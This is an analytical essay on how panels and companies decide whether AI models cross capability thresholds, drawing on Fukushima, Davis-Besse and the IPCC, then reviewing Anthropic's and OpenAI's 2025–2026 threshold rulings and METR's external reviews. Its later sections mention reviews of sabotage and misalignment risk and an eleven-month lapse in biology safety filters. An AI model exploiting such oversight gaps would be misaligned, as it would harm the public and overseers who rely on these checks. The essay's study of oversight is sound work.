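A panel that rules on whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold can lose the information in the tail of a range even though it doesn't publish one. Suppose seven members put the probability of a crossing at 10% and three put it at 70%. The average is 28%, enough to justify stopping if a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm. But the statement all ten could sign is probably something like "the evidence does not yet establish a crossing", and if release is the default, the model would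 then be released.

The treatment of ice flow is an even closer parallel. The IPCC's 2007 report left increases in ice flow out of its sea-level projections because there was no trusted method for estimating them. An AI panel may have good tests of what one copy of a model can do but no tests of what a thousand copies can do together. If it rules only on what it can measure, it treats the rest as harmless. A careful reader of the 2007 report could find the caveat and allow for more sea-level rise, but a company with a ruling of "not reached" has no reason to look for a caveat.

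Relying on peer-reviewed research, as the IPCC does, would also do more damage in AI. Ice sheets change over decades, so a study that misses one deadline is still useful for the next report. The IPCC could partly correct its 2007 omission years before the highest seas might arrive. By the time a study of an AI model passes peer review, the developer may have replaced the model. If the developer has released the model for download, nobody can recall it after a later panel corrects the mistake.

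Line-by-line approval matters less for a panel that gives a yes-or-no answer, because delegates can't soften a "yes" word by word. But they could fight over the question, as governments already do over the outlines of IPCC reports. The IPCC needs governments' approval partly because it wants nearly 200 of them to act on its findings. A panel set up under an AI treaty would need approval for the same reason, but a panel that advises a single regulator would not.

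AI panels will probably also fear raising false alarms, because a company whose model they hold back will complain at once. NASA's scientists could point to a later Arctic ozone hole, in 2011, as evidence that the danger had been real, but AI experts who stop a release may never get such evidence.

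## Capture and delay in nuclear safety decisions

After a nuclear accident or near miss, investigators can read internal emails and question engineers under oath, so they can often establish what the people in charge knew and when. Votes and published summaries seldom reveal this. At Fukushima in Japan, the company running the plant had calculated the danger almost three years before the disaster. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, US regulators drafted an order to shut down a reactor, then let it run for seven more weeks.

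### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a rule would cost one company a billion dollars and save a hundred million people ten dollars each. The company will hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, but hardly anyone will write a letter supporting it to save ten dollars. Officials who want political support or a later job in the industry have a reason to side with the company.

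An industry can also capture officials who want nothing from it, because they rely on its data or have come to share its outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls capture through a shared outlook "cultural capture".

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, editors of a 2014 book on the subject, think people allege capture too readily. A lenient decision may be an honest mistake or may be right. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that regulation shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and worked for it. This test suits Stigler's theory better than Kwak's, since an official who thinks like the industry may give it what it wants before it asks.

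### Nine years of warnings at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the main reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above the sea. In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the largest tsunami a nuclear plant should prepare for. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* reports that the method gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres for the plant, and the company raised some pumps to match. The calculation assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima.

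In July 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters contradicted that assumption. It judged that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record.

A separate government panel on disaster planning considered the warning between 2003 and 2006 and set it aside, although many members had wanted to prepare for earthquakes in places with no record of them. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the inquiry Japan's cabinet set up after the accident, reports the panel secretariat's explanation that the panel needed more persuasive evidence than the researchers did because the law would require plans for any earthquake it listed.

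In September 2006, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake and tsunami standards. TEPCO's tsunami engineers decided to use the 2002 assessment for this. In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary used it to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the level the plant was designed for. The engineers began to plan a seawall and a breakwater.

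On July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and would keep the old design level until the society answered. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* reconstructs what followed from court testimony. One engineer said he "lost heart". Another expected the study to confirm that the plant needed better defences, because nobody had technical evidence against the 2002 assessment. Toshiaki Sakai, who led the group, saw the decision as "buying time". A senior manager who had disliked the 15.7-metre figure later admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the engineers' judgment.

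The study then became a reason to do nothing else. In July 2009, Sakai's group proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami defences. A colleague asked how Sakai could expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with "an undetermined tsunami water level". Sakai had to agree, although the level was undetermined only because TEPCO had sent the question out for study.

NISA had wanted the safety checks finished by 2009. TEPCO filed incomplete interim reports that June and decided internally to finish in 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On March 3, 2011, TEPCO staff asked officials to reword a planned update of the earthquake assessment, which warned that huge tsunamis had struck the coast repeatedly. Okuyama found that a draft five days later included a caveat that the data were insufficient to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred. The cabinet's inquiry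 was less critical of the officials, noting that they had agreed only to consider clearer wording and that the version published after the disaster did not reflect TEPCO's request.

TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre calculation on March 7. Four days later, before the engineers' society had finished its study, a tsunami flooded the plant and destroyed most of its emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

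### The finding of capture

Opposition parties distrusted the cabinet's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, so Japan's parliament set up its own. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor, chaired ten members who included a seismologist, a chemist, lawyers and a former ambassador. They interviewed 1,167 people and could use parliament's powers to obtain documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) attributes the accident to "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

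The commission's best evidence was that regulators had told power companies they needn't plan for a blackout of a whole plant, then asked the companies to write the justification. A loss of power disabled the cooling at Fukushima. NISA ignored several requests for this evidence before the commission used its legal powers to get it. The commission also found that the companies had lobbied through their trade association to avoid, weaken or postpone rules. This nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, because the industry worked for weaker rules and got them.

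The argument for regulatory capture is weaker for the tsunami risk. TEPCO's managers put off the decision in 2008, and NISA seems to have learned of the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate only in the week before the disaster. But the commission found that regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and NISA still left it to TEPCO to act. A regulator that waits for a company's reports lets the company decide when it learns of a danger.

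The commission also called the relationship between companies, regulators and academics "totally inappropriate". Many members of the engineering society's tsunami subcommittee worked for power companies, which also paid for its research, so TEPCO had sent its question to a committee drawn largely from its own industry. The subcommittee's follow-up study did take the 2002 warning into account, allowing both for earthquakes anywhere along the trench and for the older view that they were confined to certain areas. The subcommittee's membership is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that TEPCO would have got the answer it wanted.

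### Whether anyone could have known

The parliamentary commission held that all the direct causes of the Fukushima accident were foreseeable. The seismologists interviewed by the cabinet's inquiry gave accounts more favorable to TEPCO. Hardly anyone had expected a magnitude-9 earthquake there, and they were divided on whether even a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. The disaster seems to have combined two types of earthquake that researchers had studied separately. But TEPCO didn't need to predict that earthquake to prepare for a flood, because flooding is a serious possibility when experts are divided over whether a plant could flood.

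Kurokawa blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and "groupism", and called the disaster "Made in Japan". Daniel Aldrich, who studies disaster recovery, found this explanation unsatisfying. In Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*, he points out that officials move into industry in many countries with large bureaucracies, and he considers the disaster primarily a technical failure. The cultural explanation also can't account for what happened in Ohio.

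The Fukushima inquiries had political motives too. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares four of them, set up by the cabinet, parliament, a private foundation and TEPCO, and reports that each founder suspected the others of bias. The inquiries still largely agreed that the plant was badly prepared and its regulator weak. TEPCO's inquiry disagreed on some points, but the company abandoned many of its views on who was responsible after a public outcry.

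Japanese courts have disagreed about what TEPCO's leaders should have foreseen. In 2022, a Tokyo district court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found "considerable scientific reliability" in the 2002 assessment. In March 2025, the Supreme Court cleared Muto and another executive of criminal charges, and in June the Tokyo High Court cancelled the 2022 award (CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*). The High Court held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders who had sued said they would appeal.

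These rulings count against the claim that TEPCO's managers knew a disaster was coming, but they don't show that waiting was sensible. A court should need strong evidence before it convicts or bankrupts someone, but a safety regulator can reasonably require watertight doors even when the chance of a flood is small.

### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

In 2001, a US nuclear plant found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of its reactor. A bad enough crack could make a nozzle shoot out and let the cooling water escape. On August 3, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why waiting was safe. An inspection required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling, at the end of March 2002.

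Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined what the NRC knew. According to their report, *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. FirstEnergy hadn't recently inspected all of its own nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The NRC could order a shutdown over a leak, but it believed it needed direct proof, which it couldn't get without shutting down the reactor. GAO called this a "Catch-22". An AI panel would face the same problem if it had to prove a model was dangerous before the developer would allow the tests that could prove it.

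NRC staff therefore drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had concluded in September that the plant failed four of five safety principles, and they sent the draft to the commissioners on November 21. At the end of the month, the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day, the company offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Staff saw value in assigning the operator, but the NRC learned after agreeing to the delay that the operator would also have regular duties.

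The NRC had also estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core. Together, these give a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. The NRC's guidelines for changes to a plant's licence generally ruled out an added risk above 1 in 100,000 per year. For the seven weeks of extra operation, the NRC calculated a risk of 1 in 200,000, which was ten times the limit in another of its guidelines. Scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives a higher risk, about 1 in 140,000. Officials told GAO that they had accepted the risk because it was temporary and they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

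GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion. In March 2002, after the reactor had shut down, workers found a pineapple-sized hole in its lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held in the cooling water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

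### Captured, or only mistaken

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was due in large part to "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough.

Bell found that staff had chosen the December 31 deadline because it gave plants five months to prepare, and that they couldn't explain why it was any safer than January 1. Nobody could have justified any exact date that way, because one more day always adds very little risk. A developer could use the same argument against a capability threshold of 80% by asking why a model that scores 81% is more dangerous than one that scores 79%. A fixed line is useful partly because it ends this kind of argument.

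The NRC's chairman replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one finding, that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier, and rejected the rest as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC had always allowed for later inspections if a company could justify them, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy couldn't. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out operating until February 16, and the inspection then found cracks of the size and type they had predicted. Meserve dismissed criticism based on the corrosion, which the staff hadn't known about, as "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

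The hindsight objection is a good defence of the judgment about cracks but a poor one of the NRC's wider oversight, because the NRC already had a warning in its files. An internal memo in 1994 had concluded that leaks could corrode a reactor lid, though too slowly to be an urgent problem. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but didn't recognise the danger. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), the inspector general notes that the NRC itself conceded an "institutional failure" over the plant's refuelling in April 2000.

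The staff were also less unanimous than they sounded. GAO found that some had been concerned about letting the reactor run, and one official said he had favoured a shutdown order by the end of December. But nobody had told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. The staff may have agreed that an accident was unlikely but disagreed about whether to risk one.

Nobody has proved capture at Davis-Besse by Carpenter and Moss's standard. GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to support or refute Bell's claim about money, because the NRC hadn't documented its key meetings. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year after the decision, but didn't explain how the plant had met the safety principles. GAO couldn't judge whether the decision had been reasonable. The gaps in the records make capture harder to prove, but they also mean the NRC can't use those records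 to rule it out.

The clearest problem was the NRC's dependence on FirstEnergy for information. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted responsibility for false statements its employees had made to the NRC about earlier inspections. A regulator can be deceived without being captured, but it is easier to deceive if it trusts the company and therefore inspects less.

### Asking for more study

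A panel that asks for more study while a reactor runs or a model stays on the market has decided to let its use continue for as long as the study takes. That decision may be right, but the panel should compare its likely consequences with those of stopping.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI model already on sale has crossed a danger line. If it has, each month of use carries a 2% chance of a disaster costing $20 billion. The expected loss is then $120 million a month (0.3 × 0.02 × $20 billion). If suspending sales would cost $80 million a month, the panel should suspend them during the study. If the chance that the model has crossed the line were below 20%, continuing sales would be cheaper. The study may be worth doing in either case.

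The same arithmetic applies to Fukushima. TEPCO had concluded from the engineering society's earlier work that a tsunami would exceed the plant's design level about once in 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of such a tsunami in the 31 months between Muto's decision and the disaster was about 0.026%. If it caused 13.3 trillion yen of damage, the expected loss from waiting was about 3.5 billion yen. TEPCO should therefore have been willing to spend up to that much on temporary protection that would have prevented the damage. If the true rate was once in 1,000 years, that limit rises to 35 billion yen. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have moved an emergency power source to higher ground, which would not have required settling the exact height of the wave.

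A study is also less useful if nobody expects it to change the decision. At least one of TEPCO's engineers thought the society would confirm that the plant needed new defences. For an engineer who expected that, the study mainly postponed the expense. Before a panel asks for more evidence, its members could write down which result would make them stop and which would make them continue. If they can't name either, they are probably avoiding the decision.

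The delay at Davis-Besse was easier to defend than the one at Fukushima, because it had an end date and led to an inspection that would answer the question. The interim protection was weak, but the delay lasted seven weeks, and the acid had been eating into the lid for years. A shutdown order in December would have revealed the hole only seven weeks earlier, while better inspections in 2000 might have revealed it almost two years earlier.

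Regulators also can't shut down every plant that concerns them. If they did, companies might stop reporting minor faults, depriving regulators of information they rely on. AI developers could react similarly if every worrying test result led to a halt. This is a reason to set a sensible risk threshold in advance, but it doesn't justify an open-ended study.

### Five commissioners or one administrator

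In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling water too soon. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

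After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were isolated from their staff and that it was unclear who was in charge. During the accident, the NRC's chairman compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to blind men staggering around making decisions. In October 1979, the Kemeny commission proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss.

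President Carter agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was badly managed but kept it as a five-member body. Defenders of this structure valued the commissioners' independence from the White House and their range of views, and a stronger chair could fix much of the management problem without a new agency. A 1980 reorganisation gave the chair control of daily administration and emergency response. The commissioners still vote on policy, rules and major cases.

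This division makes sense, because in an emergency an hour spent reaching agreement can do more harm than one person's mistake. But a single administrator may not resist pressure to delay. At Davis-Besse, the head of the NRC's reactor office made the decision, and the commissioners received the draft order only for their information. At TEPCO, one executive overruled a group of engineers who knew more about tsunamis than he did. A president could also control a single administrator more easily, although the NRC's fixed terms did not protect Hanson in 2025.

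Kemeny's commission also recommended keeping the NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety and strengthening their role, so that one person would not judge safety alone. An AI regulator could likewise have a panel judge whether a model has crossed a danger line and give one official the power to order a halt. The official could act before the panel finished, and if she let the model continue against the panel's advice, the public would know who made that decision.

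## How AI threshold decisions were made in 2025 and 2026

At Anthropic, executives make the decisions about a model and outside experts check their reasoning, somewhat as Kemeny's commission proposed for reactors. But these executives work for the model's developer, and the experts usually finish after the decision. Anthropic's cases are the best documented because it has published long risk reports and let the evaluator METR criticise them in public.

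### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, than its previous models had needed. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3 but couldn't rule it out, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which aim to make it harder to misuse a model for catastrophic harm or to steal its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, stayed under the lower standard, ASL-2.

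The decision was easier because the company only had to add safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and a missed crossing would cost $5 billion. By the C/(C + L) rule, the company should add them if the probability of a crossing is above about 1%. If its only option had been to withhold the model at a cost of $2 billion, the threshold would have been about 29%. An AI panel that can recommend only a halt will therefore need much stronger evidence than one that can also recommend better safeguards.

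Nothing in the public record suggests that capture, groupthink or delay affected this decision. It may have been a false alarm, but if so, it probably did relatively little harm.

Critics objected that Anthropic had not kept a 2023 promise to define the next standard, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, but its policy didn't publicly define that standard. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the company's reply that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The reply may describe the policy fairly, but it didn't help outsiders check what Anthropic had ruled out.

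Even when a panel is right that a model needs stronger safeguards, it may not learn that some of them are switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters for dangerous biology that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The Next Web's article was headlined *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

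### What OpenAI's "High" rating required

OpenAI took a similar precaution in February 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own policy required safeguards against the model going out of control, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, the company might have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It read the policy as requiring those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed this model did not. It acknowledged that the policy's wording was ambiguous.

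Both sides accepted that the model was "High", so asking an expert panel to rate it would not have settled the dispute. They disagreed about whether the policy set a second condition, and OpenAI both wrote the policy and interpreted it. None of the usual panel failures fits this case well. Experts on hacking could have judged the model's autonomy, but interpreting the policy's wording was closer to a legal question.

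### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In the same month, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR saw the survey questions and criticized the method in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

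The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at a probability of 10%, a quarter of what those 16 people would have believed.

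Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said in the model's system card that these respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a "no".

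| Version of the result | Chance below 50% | Other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's summary | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Contacting only the people with worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose 16 staff are evenly split on whether the model meets the threshold, but two people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The count is still 8–8. If the company then contacts everyone who ticked "yes", the two who did so by mistake switch to "no", and the count becomes 10–6 against. The company doesn't contact the two who ticked "no" by mistake, so their answers stay wrong. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

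METR thought the survey's presentation could also encourage staff to understate the model's capabilities. Staff saw ASL-4, the standard at stake, in the title and read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in ruling it out or in. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given what it had found in its trial with software developers.

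METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that. It based its agreement partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but much of it existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so a panel that has to decide before release wouldn't have that part.

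METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, METR argued, progress could accelerate enormously even with people choosing the direction. Better survey questions wouldn't have resolved this objection.

METR's proposed improvements would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer option for chances below 1% or let staff write any percentage, survey more people, use neutral wording, and record how long each person had worked with the model. It could also track earlier signs of acceleration, such as research spending and gains in algorithmic efficiency.

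The survey's framing somewhat resembled a chair opening a meeting by announcing the expected answer, which is the best-documented risk in research on groupthink. But nobody has shown that staff hid their doubts to protect the group's unity, as they would in groupthink. Nearly a third of them initially gave an answer that would have been inconvenient for Anthropic. The headline result did not include those answers, though Anthropic disclosed them in the system card.

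### Moving the research threshold

Anthropic changed its question about AI automating research during 2026. In February, it asked staff whether AI could replace a junior researcher. When it assessed its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, it was concerned with AI that could fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. Under the policy in force since July, a doubling in the pace of AI progress counts as crossing the threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. That covers METR's example, in which people still choose the direction and AI does the rest.

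This change made the threshold more relevant to the danger, but a company can also reword a threshold so that its models no longer meet it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one.

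The change is defensible, since a good textbook may also help a weapons maker significantly. But Anthropic adopted the stricter definition of a crossing when its models may already have met the looser one. The timing doesn't prove a motive. An outside body with authority over the wording could at least have required the company to report its answer under both definitions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

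Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

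The public sentence was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the possibility that mattered most for a threshold of exactly 2. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range had a similar weakness, though the IPCC did include a caveat. Anthropic hasn't explained how it chose the sentence, so the record doesn't show whether consensus pressure caused the omission.

In November, METR published its own estimates. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The table also includes two figures that Mowshowitz gives from Anthropic's system cards.

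| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's measurement with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's measurement including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

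The range of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The real uncertainty is larger because the result also depends on the choice of models and method. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

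METR also used average progress as its baseline, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025. If its fastest extended pace was 20% above METR's average, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 (1.9/1.2), well short of the threshold.

Whether the threshold has been reached also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. If progress is twice as fast and 80% of the gain comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Someone who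 thinks AI itself must double the pace would say the threshold has not been reached. But Anthropic's policy requires only that it be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, and 80% seems enough for that.

### Four readings of the same evidence

METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before.

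Cotra, who went further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, also argued that doubling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each normally brings a 3-fold gain in a year, for a 9-fold total. Doubling the pace would raise that total to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply a 27-fold gain, which is 3 × 3 × 3, so they must improve at three times their usual pace.

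Researchers must speed up by more than that. In Cotra's simple model, experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, so tripling the pace of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra also allowed for a smaller improvement in algorithms, which gave a range of four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

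In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The polls are weak support for Cotra's figure, even though the two appear to agree closely, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and developers in METR's earlier trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster. Cotra also called her figure very uncertain.

Anthropic was more cautious in its stock-market filing, writing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

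These opinions are less independent than they look, because METR worked from Anthropic's data, Cotra worked from METR's public findings, and McCandlish knew the same company from the inside. If the index overstates progress on real research, all of them could be wrong in the same direction. This is the shared-evidence problem, which limits any panel however its members vote. It differs from herding, because there is no sign that anyone followed the others against their own assessment.

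The disagreement also had little immediate effect, because under the policy only Anthropic's own determination counts.

### Reviews of models that already have successors

The dates show a clearer failure. The table compares the models covered in each risk report with METR's review of that report. METR published separate reviews of two sections of the August report.

| Models and risk | Date of models | Anthropic's report | METR's review | From models to review |
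|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | From May 2025 | Summer 2025 pilot | October 28, 2025 | About 5 months from Opus 4 |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | February 2026 | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | About 1 month |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | February 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 | About 3 months |
| July models, misalignment | July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | 97 days |
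| July models, automated research | July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 113 days |

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey took just over seven weeks. METR began on March 6, when Anthropic shared extra material, and sent the company a list of disagreements on March 25. It produced a draft on April 14 and two final versions on April 27, one assessing the original report and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections. Each step was sensible and none was especially slow, but by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly did not cover.

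If models were improving at twice their old pace, as much progress happened in the 113 days before METR's November finding as used to happen in 226. Anthropic had issued system cards for newer models in September, so the November finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold was about an earlier generation.

The process took longer than Anthropic needed to build its next models, although METR had started its work there on August 12, two days before the August report came out. The record doesn't suggest that anyone stalled, as TEPCO did when it sent the tsunami question away for study. But because development continued in the meantime, the delay had the same effect as a verdict of "not reached". It probably did little harm this time, since METR also judged the risk from the July models to be low.

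Starting the clock only at a model's public release would make the problem worse. The August report described an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model and that the company didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model can speed up research inside the company without ever reaching a customer. Including internal models helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider who knew only about released models would have seen less of the acceleration.

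### From a veto to redactions

METR has conducted reviews under different terms. For its first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report. It conceded at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

In spring 2026, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review or remove sensitive information from it, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. The October review of misalignment risk still came under the older terms, and Anthropic again used neither power. In that review, Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities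 were limited.

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften a sentence in advance. Nobody outside METR can tell whether that happened, though the review's harsh wording is some evidence that it didn't.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It kept the power to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

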